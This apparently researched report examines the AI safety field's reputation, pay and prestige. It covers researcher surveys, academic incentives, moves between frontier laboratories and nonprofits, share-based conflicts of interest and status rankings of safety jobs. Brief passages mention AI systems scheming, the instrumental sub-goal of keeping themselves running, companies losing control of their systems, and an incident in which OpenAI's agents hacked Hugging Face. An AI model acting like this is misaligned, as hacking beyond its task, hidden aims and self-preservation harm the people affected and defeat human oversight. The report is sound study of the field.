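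The two results are compatible in any case, because O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a single worry, and someone who worries most about fraud may still want more safety research. Other answers besides existential risk also concern AI safety. Another 4.0 per cent named alignment and control, 1.6 per cent named safety in general, and 10.6 per cent named malicious use, which safety teams at the laboratories also work to prevent. Together with existential risk, these come to just under 20 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers were counted in more than one category.

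There is less evidence about what researchers think of the work itself. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers about an alignment problem raised by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who argues that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Fifty-four per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

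Of these surveys, Field's comes closest to measuring opinion of the research itself, because Field asked participants whether they agreed that safety work wastes time. Only 17 per cent agreed, and the 18 people from industry rejected the statement even more firmly than the ten safety researchers did. But only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, and those who consider safety research a waste of time may have been less willing to answer a survey about it.

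Many of the respondents did not know the field's basic ideas. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. (Field's abstract puts the share who had heard of it at 21 per cent, which is actually the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

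Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism about AI safety than real disagreement does, but his evidence is thin. The correlations between knowing the terms and holding particular beliefs about risk were no stronger than 0.3, and scepticism may cause the unfamiliarity, since people who think a subject silly are unlikely to read about it. Participants' opinions also changed little after they read a short passage, which in most cases argued that advanced technology could be dangerous.

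Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, came closest to asking about careers in interviews with 97 AI researchers in early 2022. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates wrote in a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most had thought little about alignment or about the future fifty or more years ahead. Three quarters had heard of AI safety, but *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

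Of 55 researchers who discussed with Gates whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. The share is probably lower among researchers in general, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments for it. Those who weren't interested said that they had other priorities and skills, that they weren't at the forefront of such research, or that they would first need to see examples of the danger in current systems. Concern for their reputation was not among the main reasons they gave, although not everyone would admit to this motive.

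Two thirds of researchers wanted more safety work in 2019, yet Krueger remembers a taboo. The broad definition of safety explains some of this, since a researcher could support work on robustness and still laugh at talk of extinction. Researchers may also have misjudged one another's views. A professor who privately took the risk seriously but expected ridicule would have kept quiet, and her silence would have made her colleagues more cautious too. None of these surveys measured what researchers thought their colleagues believed, so this second explanation is a guess.

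Senior researchers control the jobs, so it would matter if the sceptics were mainly senior. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that in AI Impacts' 2022 data, researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, noticed the same pattern in conversations with more than 100 academics. But in the much larger 2023 survey, seniority had little effect on researchers' estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome. The difference may always have been small, or it may have faded as professors changed their minds.

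### How universities confer prestige

An academic career depends at every stage on the judgement of other academics. A doctoral student needs a supervisor who will take on the topic. Anonymous reviewers then decide whether a conference accepts the student's papers, and other researchers decide whether to cite them. Many members of hiring committees don't know the subject closely, so they rely on publication venues, citation counts and letters from senior professors. A new professor must then persuade a grant panel to fund the work. If people at each stage slightly prefer a more familiar subject, a student who chooses an unfashionable one may lose out several times without meeting open hostility.

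Some safety researchers have now passed all of these stages. Krueger is a professor in Montreal, and Saphra is about to become one at Boston University. Russell founded a centre for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016. In 2024 Bengio, Hinton and other eminent researchers published a warning about extreme AI risks in *Science*. These cases show that a career in the subject is possible, but there seem to be no figures on whether someone who studies the control of advanced AI has the same chance of a faculty post as an equally good researcher in computer vision.

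How a researcher describes safety work probably affects how other people regard it. A paper on robustness or interpretability belongs to an established part of machine learning, and reviewers can judge it without having a view on extinction. Hobbhahn found that when he discussed safety with academics, sending them papers that the academic community had already accepted helped greatly. The tactic is sensible, but it also shows how much academics rely on other academics' approval when they judge an unfamiliar field.

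Grants are the weakest part of the field's academic position. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, so most safety organisations turn to donors. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, including universities. This money pays for students and computing power, but a university department may well be more impressed by a grant won in open competition before a panel of scientists than by a donation from a funder with a known cause.

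Publishing norms are loosening throughout machine learning. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference, so researchers have less reason to publish at NeurIPS or ICML. If online attention counts for more and conference papers for less, publishing informally puts safety researchers at less of a disadvantage, though this is little help to those whose hiring committees still count conference papers.

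### Whether separate institutions cost the field its standing

AI safety researchers have long relied on their own forums, fellowships and funders. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and co-authors, argues that this arrangement sustains itself because the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other. One reader of Gates's transcripts, who was sympathetic to the interviews, worried that the field had become insular towards mainstream AI researchers, many of whom had thought about general AI for their whole careers.

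Critics say this has damaged both the work and its reputation. Transformer reports frustration among researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI concerned with human language, at newcomers who study how models work internally without reading or publishing in the usual academic venues. The researchers complain that these newcomers rediscover existing methods. Another group of researchers, who take the dangers seriously, compared work on "scheming" (AI systems secretly pursuing their own aims) with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see. They also pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the scheming papers.

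The main AI safety forum, LessWrong, carries careful technical discussion of alignment alongside posts on transhumanism and "techno-eugenics". Krueger has written there that some established academics read its more confident claims and conclude that its members don't know enough to recognise the gaps in their knowledge.

Defenders reply that speed matters more. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in fields outside frontier AI. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described the attitude of someone who expects human-level AI within two years and feels there is no time to spend writing. Working with familiar people also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, found it much easier to recruit people he already knew than to vet strangers from the internet. Peer review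 in computer science is also a weak alternative when overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

This reply is persuasive for the field's early years. Professors who thought the subject fringe were not going to train its students or fund its research, so its separate institutions were at least partly a result of its low standing. The reply is less persuasive today, because machine learning researchers in all areas now post their papers online before review. A safety researcher can publish work on the day it is finished and still submit it to a conference, which adds only the time needed to write a proper paper.

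Krueger's own enquiries also suggest that speed was never the only reason safety researchers outside universities didn't publish in the usual places. In 2023 he listed the reasons they gave him. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, others that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and others that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Only the last has much to do with urgency. Someone who doesn't know how to write a conference paper could learn in a few months with a good co-author, and would gain some standing among academics with little harm to the research.

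### Students, other employers and the public

Students no longer need much persuading to work on AI safety. Saphra called it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and said universities have no shortage of students for it. Applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. This is strong evidence that young people want to do the work, but weaker evidence that they expect it to bring prestige, because MATS offers a route into a growing industry and students have wanted to join every part of AI during this period.

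*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) cites two polls that used the exact wording of the 2023 statement on extinction. About 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024, compared with 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters in July 2023. The polls surveyed very different people in different years, so the gap may not mean much. It does suggest that students at an elite university, whom safety employers would like to recruit, are not especially worried.

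There seems to be no evidence on whether employers outside AI, such as banks or hospitals, would regard two years at a safety nonprofit as an advantage, an oddity or a gap in a CV. They would presumably find the name of a famous laboratory easier to interpret.

The public worries about AI more than researchers do. In a British government survey in 2023, 28 per cent of respondents said that the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with only 9 per cent of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues. But respondents were not asked what they thought of AI safety workers. People who worry about AI might be grateful to them, as people are to those who fight epidemics, or might equally be suspicious of them, since many are paid by the companies that build the systems.

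In a Pew survey cited by Transformer, the vast majority of Americans were confident that scientists act in the public interest. Safety researchers could share in that trust if the public thought of them as scientists. But some don't think of themselves that way, and those who avoid peer review and formal credentials give the public less reason to see them as scientists. So far, no evidence shows that public worry about AI has raised esteem for the people who work on its safety.

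### Outside the United States and Britain

Krueger's memoir is evidence from a third country, Canada, though Montreal's AI researchers belong to much the same professional world as those in California. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues reached people in 92 countries, and 17 per cent of respondents worked in low- and middle-income ones, mostly China and India. But it was only in English, and its questions were about worries over AI, not the standing of particular careers. In AI Impacts' 2022 data, researchers who took their first degrees in North America were more sympathetic to alignment research than those who took theirs elsewhere, which is weak evidence that the field's reputation is lower in Europe and Asia.

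*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by contrast, suggests that AI safety is no longer a fringe subject. It sets out research aims that AI researchers from across the world agree on, though its contributors rank those aims differently. But a Chinese professor could endorse the whole agenda and still steer her own students towards something else, and no survey appears to have asked researchers in China or India whether they would.

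## Why many safety workers choose the frontier laboratories

Safety researchers who publicly explain why they chose Anthropic or OpenAI over a nonprofit, a university or a government institute talk mainly about reasons other than money, such as the models they can study and the decisions they hope to influence. Shares alone could explain the choice, and these researchers may be playing down the money. If they mean what they say, though, a nonprofit that matched a laboratory's total compensation would still lack much of what attracts them.

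### What a laboratory offers besides money

Technical researchers at a laboratory can work on models that nobody outside the company can use. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay on whether to join a laboratory, lists several kinds of research that benefit. Some researchers test whether a new model has dangerous abilities and whether the company's safeguards would contain them. Others build "model organisms", which are models that display a particular danger so that researchers can test remedies on them. Others study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Outsiders can do some of this with public models, but Chandar and Frazier (2026) write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that OpenAI's researchers have models months ahead of those.

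Laboratories also have far more computing power. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Safety researchers seldom need that much, but those who study a model's internal computations want copies saved at different stages of its training and enough chips to experiment on them. Even *Don't just aim for frontier labs*, an essay urging safety specialists to work at the banks, hospitals and software firms that use AI, accepts that most of this is available only at the laboratories. Researchers also have to be at a laboratory to see how people misuse a model across nearly all of its customers.

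Some laboratory employees, however, told Transformer that they had little more of this access than academics do. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, said that researchers without access to a model may still feel that their work is less relevant. The belief that serious work happens only inside the companies can therefore attract people even to jobs that offer little extra access.

Influence on products is harder to get outside the frontier laboratories. Someone on Anthropic's safeguards team who finds a new way to trick Claude, the company's AI model, can take the problem to the people training the next version. An academic who finds the same flaw has to publish it or email the company and hope that someone there fixes it.

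Laboratory staff give up some freedom to publish in return. One former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts, mostly worrying about how they would look. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial concerns and suspects that such insulation is harder to maintain now.

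A laboratory's name can also help its employees get later jobs. When Devin Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in June 2026, the center titled its announcement *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). The announcement says he had led work on tools and infrastructure for training xAI's Grok models. Most people would call that capabilities work, but a safety organisation presented it as a qualification for its top job.

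### How a safety reputation helps a laboratory recruit

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. He complained that safety had taken second place to products, and by the end of the month he had joined Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024) pointed out in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that his new job sounded almost identical to his old one. She concluded that a company's safety record might be starting to matter in a contest that people usually discussed in terms of salaries and chips.

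Leike's case is better evidence than most because his work hardly changed when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. But his pay at the two companies is not public. OpenAI had also failed to give his team the resources it had promised, so he may have wanted computing power as much as a more careful employer. Lazzaro thought Anthropic gained the most from such departures. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI, in 2020, because they thought it was putting commercial products first.

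By 2026 laboratories also had to think about keeping their researchers. One OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep the best ones. This is one anonymous opinion, but the companies' behaviour gives it some support. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state AI laws to supporting some, though the company attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology.

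A laboratory can also lose its reputation for safety. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working for the company, so its other recruits now have reason to question whether it deserves the reputation that attracted them.

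### Moves into and out of the laboratories

Nobody seems to publish figures on how many safety workers move between employers each year. The most useful count comes from METR's founder, who was answering a complaint that METR had used up too much of the field's talent. She listed from memory 30 people at Anthropic who had arrived with several years' experience of technical safety work. Twenty-one had gained it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine at universities or nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about two or so, and thought there might be as many again whom she was unsure about.

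If her list is typical, Anthropic built its senior safety staff mostly by hiring from other laboratories. Such hiring moves expertise between companies without taking it from nonprofits. Nine people are still a serious loss to organisations as small as Redwood Research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of published material on hiring, concludes that senior people are scarce and that the field probably needs more leaders, but warns that many of the available sources are old or unreliable.

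METR's founder said that only two or three of its staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before. A critic replied that about half the people on its staff list had been involved in the field for years. Both could be right, because the critic also counted people who had made grants, held summer fellowships or worked on policy. METR seems to have given many people their first full-time technical safety job, which adds to the field, but it also competes with other nonprofits for people who might have done other useful work.

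Universities are losing well-known AI researchers. 张 (Zhang), in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information from July 2026, names four academics who had joined laboratories that year. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta, Maissam Barkeshli to Anthropic, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California to Google DeepMind, on academic leave. The summary describes computing power as the constant attraction. It doesn't say that any of the four took a safety job, so these moves are evidence about AI professors in general.

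People have also left laboratories for safety work elsewhere:

- Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR.
- Joshua Achiam, who had worked on safety and policy at OpenAI for nearly nine years, announced in July that he was leaving to work on safe AI outside a major laboratory, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).
- Geoffrey Irving spent eight years in industry, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, before he became chief scientist of the British AI Security Institute.
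- Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and now heads safety at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Kim and Coxon bring the number of named departures to seven, which is more than the number of named arrivals from outside the industry. These counts do not show that laboratories are losing safety staff overall, because the news covers resignations over extinction but not new computer science PhDs joining safety teams. The departures do show that high pay and shares do not keep everyone, and that nonprofits and governments can attract some very senior people.

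Irving's reason had little to do with pay. He told TIME (*Geoffrey Irving*) that even laboratories that want to put safety ahead of economic pressure cannot easily do so.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote long reports on how AI systems might seek power or deceive the people who train them. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written principles for how it should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains in unusual detail why someone this worried about AI would help a company build it.

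He thought the job suited his background and that working there might be the best way for him to help. After years of writing about frontier AI from a distance, he also wanted to see how it was developed and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice. He acknowledged that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions will not help much. He gave this objection some weight but decided the work was worth trying.

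Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, because a company at the frontier can study the most capable models, share what it learns and support regulation with some credibility. He is less sure of this than he would like to be. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and doesn't think any private company should be able to impose such a risk. But he treats whether to work there as a separate question. He would not refuse the job merely because the company did more harm than good, since a person can do useful work inside a harmful institution.

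He also accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent. People there might come to think alike, people elsewhere might hesitate to criticise a likely future employer, and the same researchers might be more useful spread across more organisations. He decided he could do his particular job better at Anthropic, but admitted that he was adding to the problem.

Before joining, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he needed its approval only for writing about his work there. He said he would consider leaving if he could no longer write as he wanted. Communications staff at his old and new employers saw his account before he published it, so it may be more diplomatic than his private reasoning. But he still wrote that there was a serious chance his new employer would help cause human extinction, so the account can't have been softened very much.

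His account is relevant to the third premise, that differences in pay and prestige change where people work. He did not give pay or prestige as his reason for moving, and a higher salary at Open Philanthropy would not have let him work on Claude's principles. But he did not say whether he would have moved for the same pay, or claim that money was irrelevant.

### Shares as a conflict of interest

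Soon after Carlsmith's announcement, a critic asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares. The critic argued that someone who judges whether an AI model is safe should not lose a fortune for finding it unsafe. This concern is worth taking seriously because the sums are large. An employee with $10 million in Anthropic shares would lose $500,000 if a delayed release lowered the share price by 5 per cent.

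Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. He weighed this against the good he could do by giving the money away, as well as security, freedom to choose later jobs, and help for his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and to reconsider once he knew more about his role. In his original essay he had also promised to live so that he could comfortably leave, or see the shares fall in value.

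An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion was less worried. He had made a binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity, and he said he rarely thought about their value when he argued for something that would cost the company money. He thought that friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job biased him far more. Another reader replied, correctly, that people often don't notice what influences them, so the employee's testimony is weak evidence in either direction. The pledge doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, because a person who hopes to give $5 million to good causes still has a reason to want the share price to stay up.

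Carlsmith described two policies that would remove the incentive created by shares without making safety jobs less attractive. A laboratory could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash while keeping their total compensation equal to their colleagues'. Expecting safety staff to refuse their shares, by contrast, would amount to a large pay cut for safety work but not for capabilities work. Carlsmith thought this would deter strong researchers who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money, a group he expected to grow.

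Anthropic's stock market listing makes the conflict easier to manage, because employees can now sell their shares, except those they haven't yet received.

### The case against joining, and the replies

Besides objecting to the shares, critics of the laboratories argue that these companies mainly produce faster progress towards AI systems that nobody knows how to control, and that safety research often helps them do it. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a discovery about how models work inside may lead to a cheaper way to train them. On this view, even a safety researcher who refuses to do capabilities work will contribute to it.

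The critics dispute the usual reasons for joining. A researcher who hopes to warn the public would need to be senior enough to see the evidence, could probably do it only once, and might find that the evidence did not convince outsiders. Others hope to change the company's course, but many safety-minded people tried that at OpenAI and left. Someone who wants experience first is probably already good enough to work elsewhere, because laboratories now set such a high standard for hiring. The critics would rather see these people at METR, Redwood Research, a government institute or a policy organisation.

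Supporters of joining reply that somebody inside has to apply what outsiders discover. If the laboratories employed no alignment researchers, a good method published by a nonprofit might go unused. Supporters also accuse the critics of being fatalistic about companies but not about nonprofits. One supporter argued that raising the chance of success from 20 per cent to 20.01 per cent would be an extraordinary achievement for one person.

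Let *p* be the chance that the laboratories learn to control very advanced AI and *q* the chance that the nonprofits do. Assume that the two are independent and that either success is enough. The chance that somebody succeeds is then *p* + *q* − *pq*. A researcher who joins a laboratory raises *p* a little, but if her work also speeds up AI development, the nonprofits have less time and *q* falls. Each percentage point added to *p* raises the overall chance by 1 − *q* points, and each point taken from *q* lowers it by 1 − *p* points.

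One critic supposed, for the sake of argument, that *p* was 20 per cent and *q* was 80 per cent. The researcher's 0.01 points are then worth only 0.002, and a fall in *q* of 0.0025 points would cancel them. If the nonprofits' chance were also 20 per cent, *q* would have to fall by the full 0.01 points, four times as much. So people who rate the nonprofits' chances highly have more reason to avoid the laboratories. The formula also assumes that laboratories would adopt a nonprofit's solution, which supporters of joining doubt.

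Events in 2026 weaken the critics' claim that nobody inside can change what a company does. Researchers influenced OpenAI's political spending and its position on state laws, and more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". But Curi attributes this influence mainly to a small group of elite researchers who are very hard to replace. A new recruit at a company with over 5,000 employees has much less influence. Everyone faces limits, too. In early October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. None of these successes slowed the development of a model, which is what the critics most want.

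Both sides also accuse each other of believing what suits them, which does not help settle who is right. A critic suggested that people find it convenient to think ordinary machine learning will solve alignment, because that belief lets them take enjoyable, well-paid jobs without guilt. A supporter replied that he had heard the same said of theoretical alignment research, which offers pleasant nonprofit jobs away from the competition of mainstream machine learning.

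### The loss of independent expertise

Carlsmith and his critics are mostly concerned with what one person should do, while Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, academics at Stanford and the University of Texas, worry about the combined effect of many people's choices. They describe friends and colleagues leaving universities for what they call the "Silicon Tower", a small group of companies where knowledge of AI is becoming concentrated. As professors and students leave, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

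Chandar and Frazier add that the gap grows by itself. At OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the median researcher works, so people inside become more productive as well as better informed. An academic who stays outside has weaker tools for checking the laboratories' work.

Each researcher who joins Anthropic may be right that she can do more good there, and her departure makes little difference to a university system with thousands of computer scientists. But if most of the people who understand frontier models make the same choice, a government that wants independent advice on a new model will find few people to ask.

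The loss would be smaller if people came back. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that academics would ideally learn from industry and then return to teach. He expects most colleagues now on leave at laboratories to stay there, because it would be hard to give up such resources and return to working with poorly equipped graduate students. But Irving and Christiano did take what they had learned into government, which would have found it hard to gain the same knowledge any other way. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* warns universities against competing with technology companies on pay to keep professors, partly because wage inequality among academics is already growing.

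More independent experts would still be of limited use if they could not see what they were meant to assess. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants companies to disclose more and submit to independent assessment, and he is joining METR partly to show that such checks are possible.

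### Whether laboratories set the standard of prestige

Some people in the field say that safety researchers now admire a laboratory job most. No survey has measured this, but there are signs of it. The Center for AI Safety advertised its president's time at xAI, and TIME introduces Irving, a government scientist, by listing the laboratories he had worked for. Carlsmith mentions "bad status dynamics" among the dangers of concentrating talent at Anthropic. Laboratories may also influence which research people admire. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of funders associated with them.

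University hiring committees and campaigners against the laboratories have their own standards. Transformer reports that in the early 2010s DeepMind already offered people interested in alignment more prestige than universities could, along with better resources and time for research. The companies have since become far richer and more famous, so their approval probably counts for more now.

The appeal of a laboratory job matters most for people who assess the companies. An evaluator at a nonprofit may need a laboratory's permission to test its unreleased models, may have worked there, and may hope to work there next. If a young evaluator's ideal job is at Anthropic, she has a reason to be tactful about its models even if she owns no Anthropic shares. Personal ties add to this. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from laboratories, and Transformer found that nearly every safety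 researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends or partners at a laboratory or in the same office.

Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled these conflicts in good faith, and former insiders are often the harshest critics. Benton blames competition for making every frontier company neglect safety, and thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck. In that incident, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated the attack and published its findings. It would have struggled to do so without staff who understand how laboratories work, and most people with that understanding have worked at one.

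## Which kinds of safety work carry the most status inside the field

Safety workers also rank one another by the kind of work they do. By most accounts, a researcher with a well-known paper gets more admiration than the colleague who recruited her or the one who keeps the organisation running. Nobody seems to have surveyed safety workers about this, and nearly all the evidence is testimony, much of it from people who do the less admired jobs and want more people to join them.

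### The order of esteem

Technical researchers are at or near the top. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a guide to senior management jobs, warns that research often gets more acclaim than operations or strategy, especially from outsiders, who may never see the operational work. Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) explains why: researchers produce something that other people can read, judge and credit to them. So do people who write a lot for the field's forums, and Ryan Kidd of MATS puts them alongside researchers.

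Some kinds of research also carry less status than others. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less than other respondents did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. The survey covered methods rather than jobs, and only 32 of the 93 were technical researchers. Still, a psychologist on a safety team might have to explain why her work is valuable.

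People disagree most about the status of leaders. Kidd thinks the field undervalues founders, but someone with long experience of hiring in the field said leadership and strategy probably had the highest status, with policy expertise close behind. The same person thought management and communications had less status than they deserve, because technical people underestimate them.

Field-building appears to carry low status. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* partly because she and her colleagues were more excited about such work than the AI safety community seemed to be.

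| Role | Apparent standing | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | High | Kidd, 80,000 Hours, Hazell |
| Writer | High | Kidd |
| Founder or leader | Disputed | Kidd says too low, others say high |
| Policy specialist | Fairly high | One experienced recruiter |
| Research or programme manager | Lower | The same recruiter, on management in general |
| Operations staff | Low | 80,000 Hours |
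| Field-builder | Low | Kidd, Bergal |
| Grantmaker | Mixed | Hazell |

Pay seems to follow a similar order, though the less admired jobs aren't badly paid. 80,000 Hours offered £112,000 to £130,000 in August 2026 for a London-based role running its database of job candidates. That is about half of what Anthropic has advertised for research posts in Britain.

### Kidd's argument about founders

In November 2025 Kidd argued that AI safety undervalues founders. He disclosed that he had a stake in the question as a founder and field-builder, and admitted that he had less evidence than he would have liked.

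Kidd first claims that founders multiply other people's work, because someone who starts a training programme adds the output of everyone it trains, while a researcher adds only her own. At MATS, applications from would-be mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and those from fellows 1.8-fold, but the number of researchers entering the field was growing only 1.25-fold. Kidd wants the field to become ten to a hundred times larger within eight years, but growth of 1.25-fold a year would make it only about six times larger.

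He also argues that the people most alarmed by AI tend to be sceptical, cautious and fond of theory, whereas a founder has to win over investors and launch unfinished products. Few people have both temperaments, he says, so the field would suffer if it discouraged those who do.

Kidd argues that the field discourages would-be founders. He says research brings more status, often better pay, and easier access to shared offices and advisers, so an ambitious newcomer does best to become a researcher. As evidence, he points to the 80,000 Hours podcast, where founders from the field who appear as guests nearly always do a lot of research themselves, while the people who built training programmes get little attention. He attributes this partly to the academic origins of effective altruism and partly to funders who feared rapid growth. He concludes that would-be founders are leaving the field, and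 that the field should deliberately raise their status.

The growth figures are the best evidence for this argument, but they don't show that a lack of founders is holding the field back. A shortage of money or of strong applicants could produce the same gap. The evidence about status is harder to interpret. The successful founders Kidd names, such as Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, have mostly done research as well. He takes this as a sign that the field respects founders only for their technical work, but it could equally mean that safety organisations succeed when their leader is good at research.

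*There should be more AI safety orgs*, by a founder of Apollo Research, made this complaint before Kidd did, arguing that existing organisations were growing too slowly to absorb the available talent. Its author admitted to being biased, having just started an organisation.

### Objections to raising founders' status

One MATS mentor replied that founding an organisation is already "pretty high status", at least once it appears to be doing well. He was more worried about encouraging inexperienced people to try, because founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing, usually without a mentor and often without a clear sign when they are wrong. He thought most attempts to start interpretability organisations were doomed, and struggled to name a successful safety organisation without a highly experienced co-founder.

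Kidd replied that MATS had approached the critic himself as a mentor when he had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience, and that he had become one of the best in the field. This is a good reply, but a bad founder can waste several years of an organisation's money and staff time, which is a bigger loss than the few fellows' time a bad mentor wastes.

Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations, but he thought people could learn on the job to run training programmes, advocacy groups or product companies. Other readers objected that advocates and field-builders need to understand what they are promoting or building. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about cases such as whether a capable recent graduate should set up a fellowship programme.

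Another reader challenged the idea that the field needs bolder founders. The reader argued that investors like risk-takers because an investor can lose only the money she puts in, but a safety organisation could leave the world worse off than if it had never existed, so its founder should be cautious. Kidd thought serious harm unlikely, except from something like a new frontier AI company or a toxic advocacy group.

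The hardest objection to answer about these new organisations is that a nonprofit can do useless work for years if its funders like it, whereas a company that makes something nobody wants runs out of customers. One critic wrote that safety nonprofits get their feedback mainly from funders, from the laboratories, and from San Francisco Bay Area ideas of prestige, which the laboratories largely shape. A founder who wants to grow quickly also needs money from Coefficient Giving, so an ambitious organiser without strong research opinions will tend to build whatever these groups already want. The critic had more hope for researchers who reluctantly start a team because they see work that needs doing and can't do it alone. He added that a sceptic could say much the same of MATS, which spends scarce charitable money training recruits for very rich companies.

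Kidd replied that MATS deliberately chooses mentors who disagree with one another and requires people to declare conflicts of interest. These are sensible precautions, but they don't show whether MATS's work is useful. For-profit companies might be better at learning whether their own work is useful. One speaker in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 podcast, argues that many of them get more feedback from reality because they have to earn revenue. But customers pay for what they want, which may not be safety, and one of Kidd's readers thought it very difficult to find a useful safety idea that investors would fund.

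This objection applies to status as well as money. If the laboratories largely decide whom the Bay Area admires, giving founders more prestige could produce many new organisations without making the field more independent.

### Who applies and who gets hired

Employers receive plenty of applications for non-research jobs, which suggests that low status isn't keeping people away from them. Topaz, agucova and Bates (2026), in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers*, report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants. Vacancies for generalists, who manage, recruit and organise, attract hundreds of applications, but often no more than five come from people with the required competence, commitment and knowledge of AI safety. These claims rest on anecdotes from unnamed organisations. The report also announces a training programme for generalists, the Generator Residency,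 so Topaz, agucova and Bates had a reason to stress the shortage.

Other evidence supports them, though. 80,000 Hours cites two surveys, one of them its own, in which safety organisations named senior management and operations posts as the hardest to fill. A participant in the Generator Residency found that only seven of 27 searches for senior operations staff had succeeded in the six months to mid-July 2026. Many had attracted hundreds of applicants. In extreme cases, a team of fewer than ten people had put the equivalent of one full-time employee into the search for several months. The leader of one small research organisation, however, told interviewers that a personal referral had solved the problem.

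Topaz and her co-authors say that an organisation can usually hire an accountant, lawyer or personnel specialist who knows nothing about AI safety. The operations jobs that are harder to fill involve more judgement. A chief operating officer turns the organisation's strategy into systems for hiring, pay and management, and a chief of staff takes over part of the chief executive's work. Both may have to make decisions for the leader. 80,000 Hours points out that an organisation whose staff think humanity could be extinct in ten years will spend its money differently from an ordinary charity, so its managers need to understand why.

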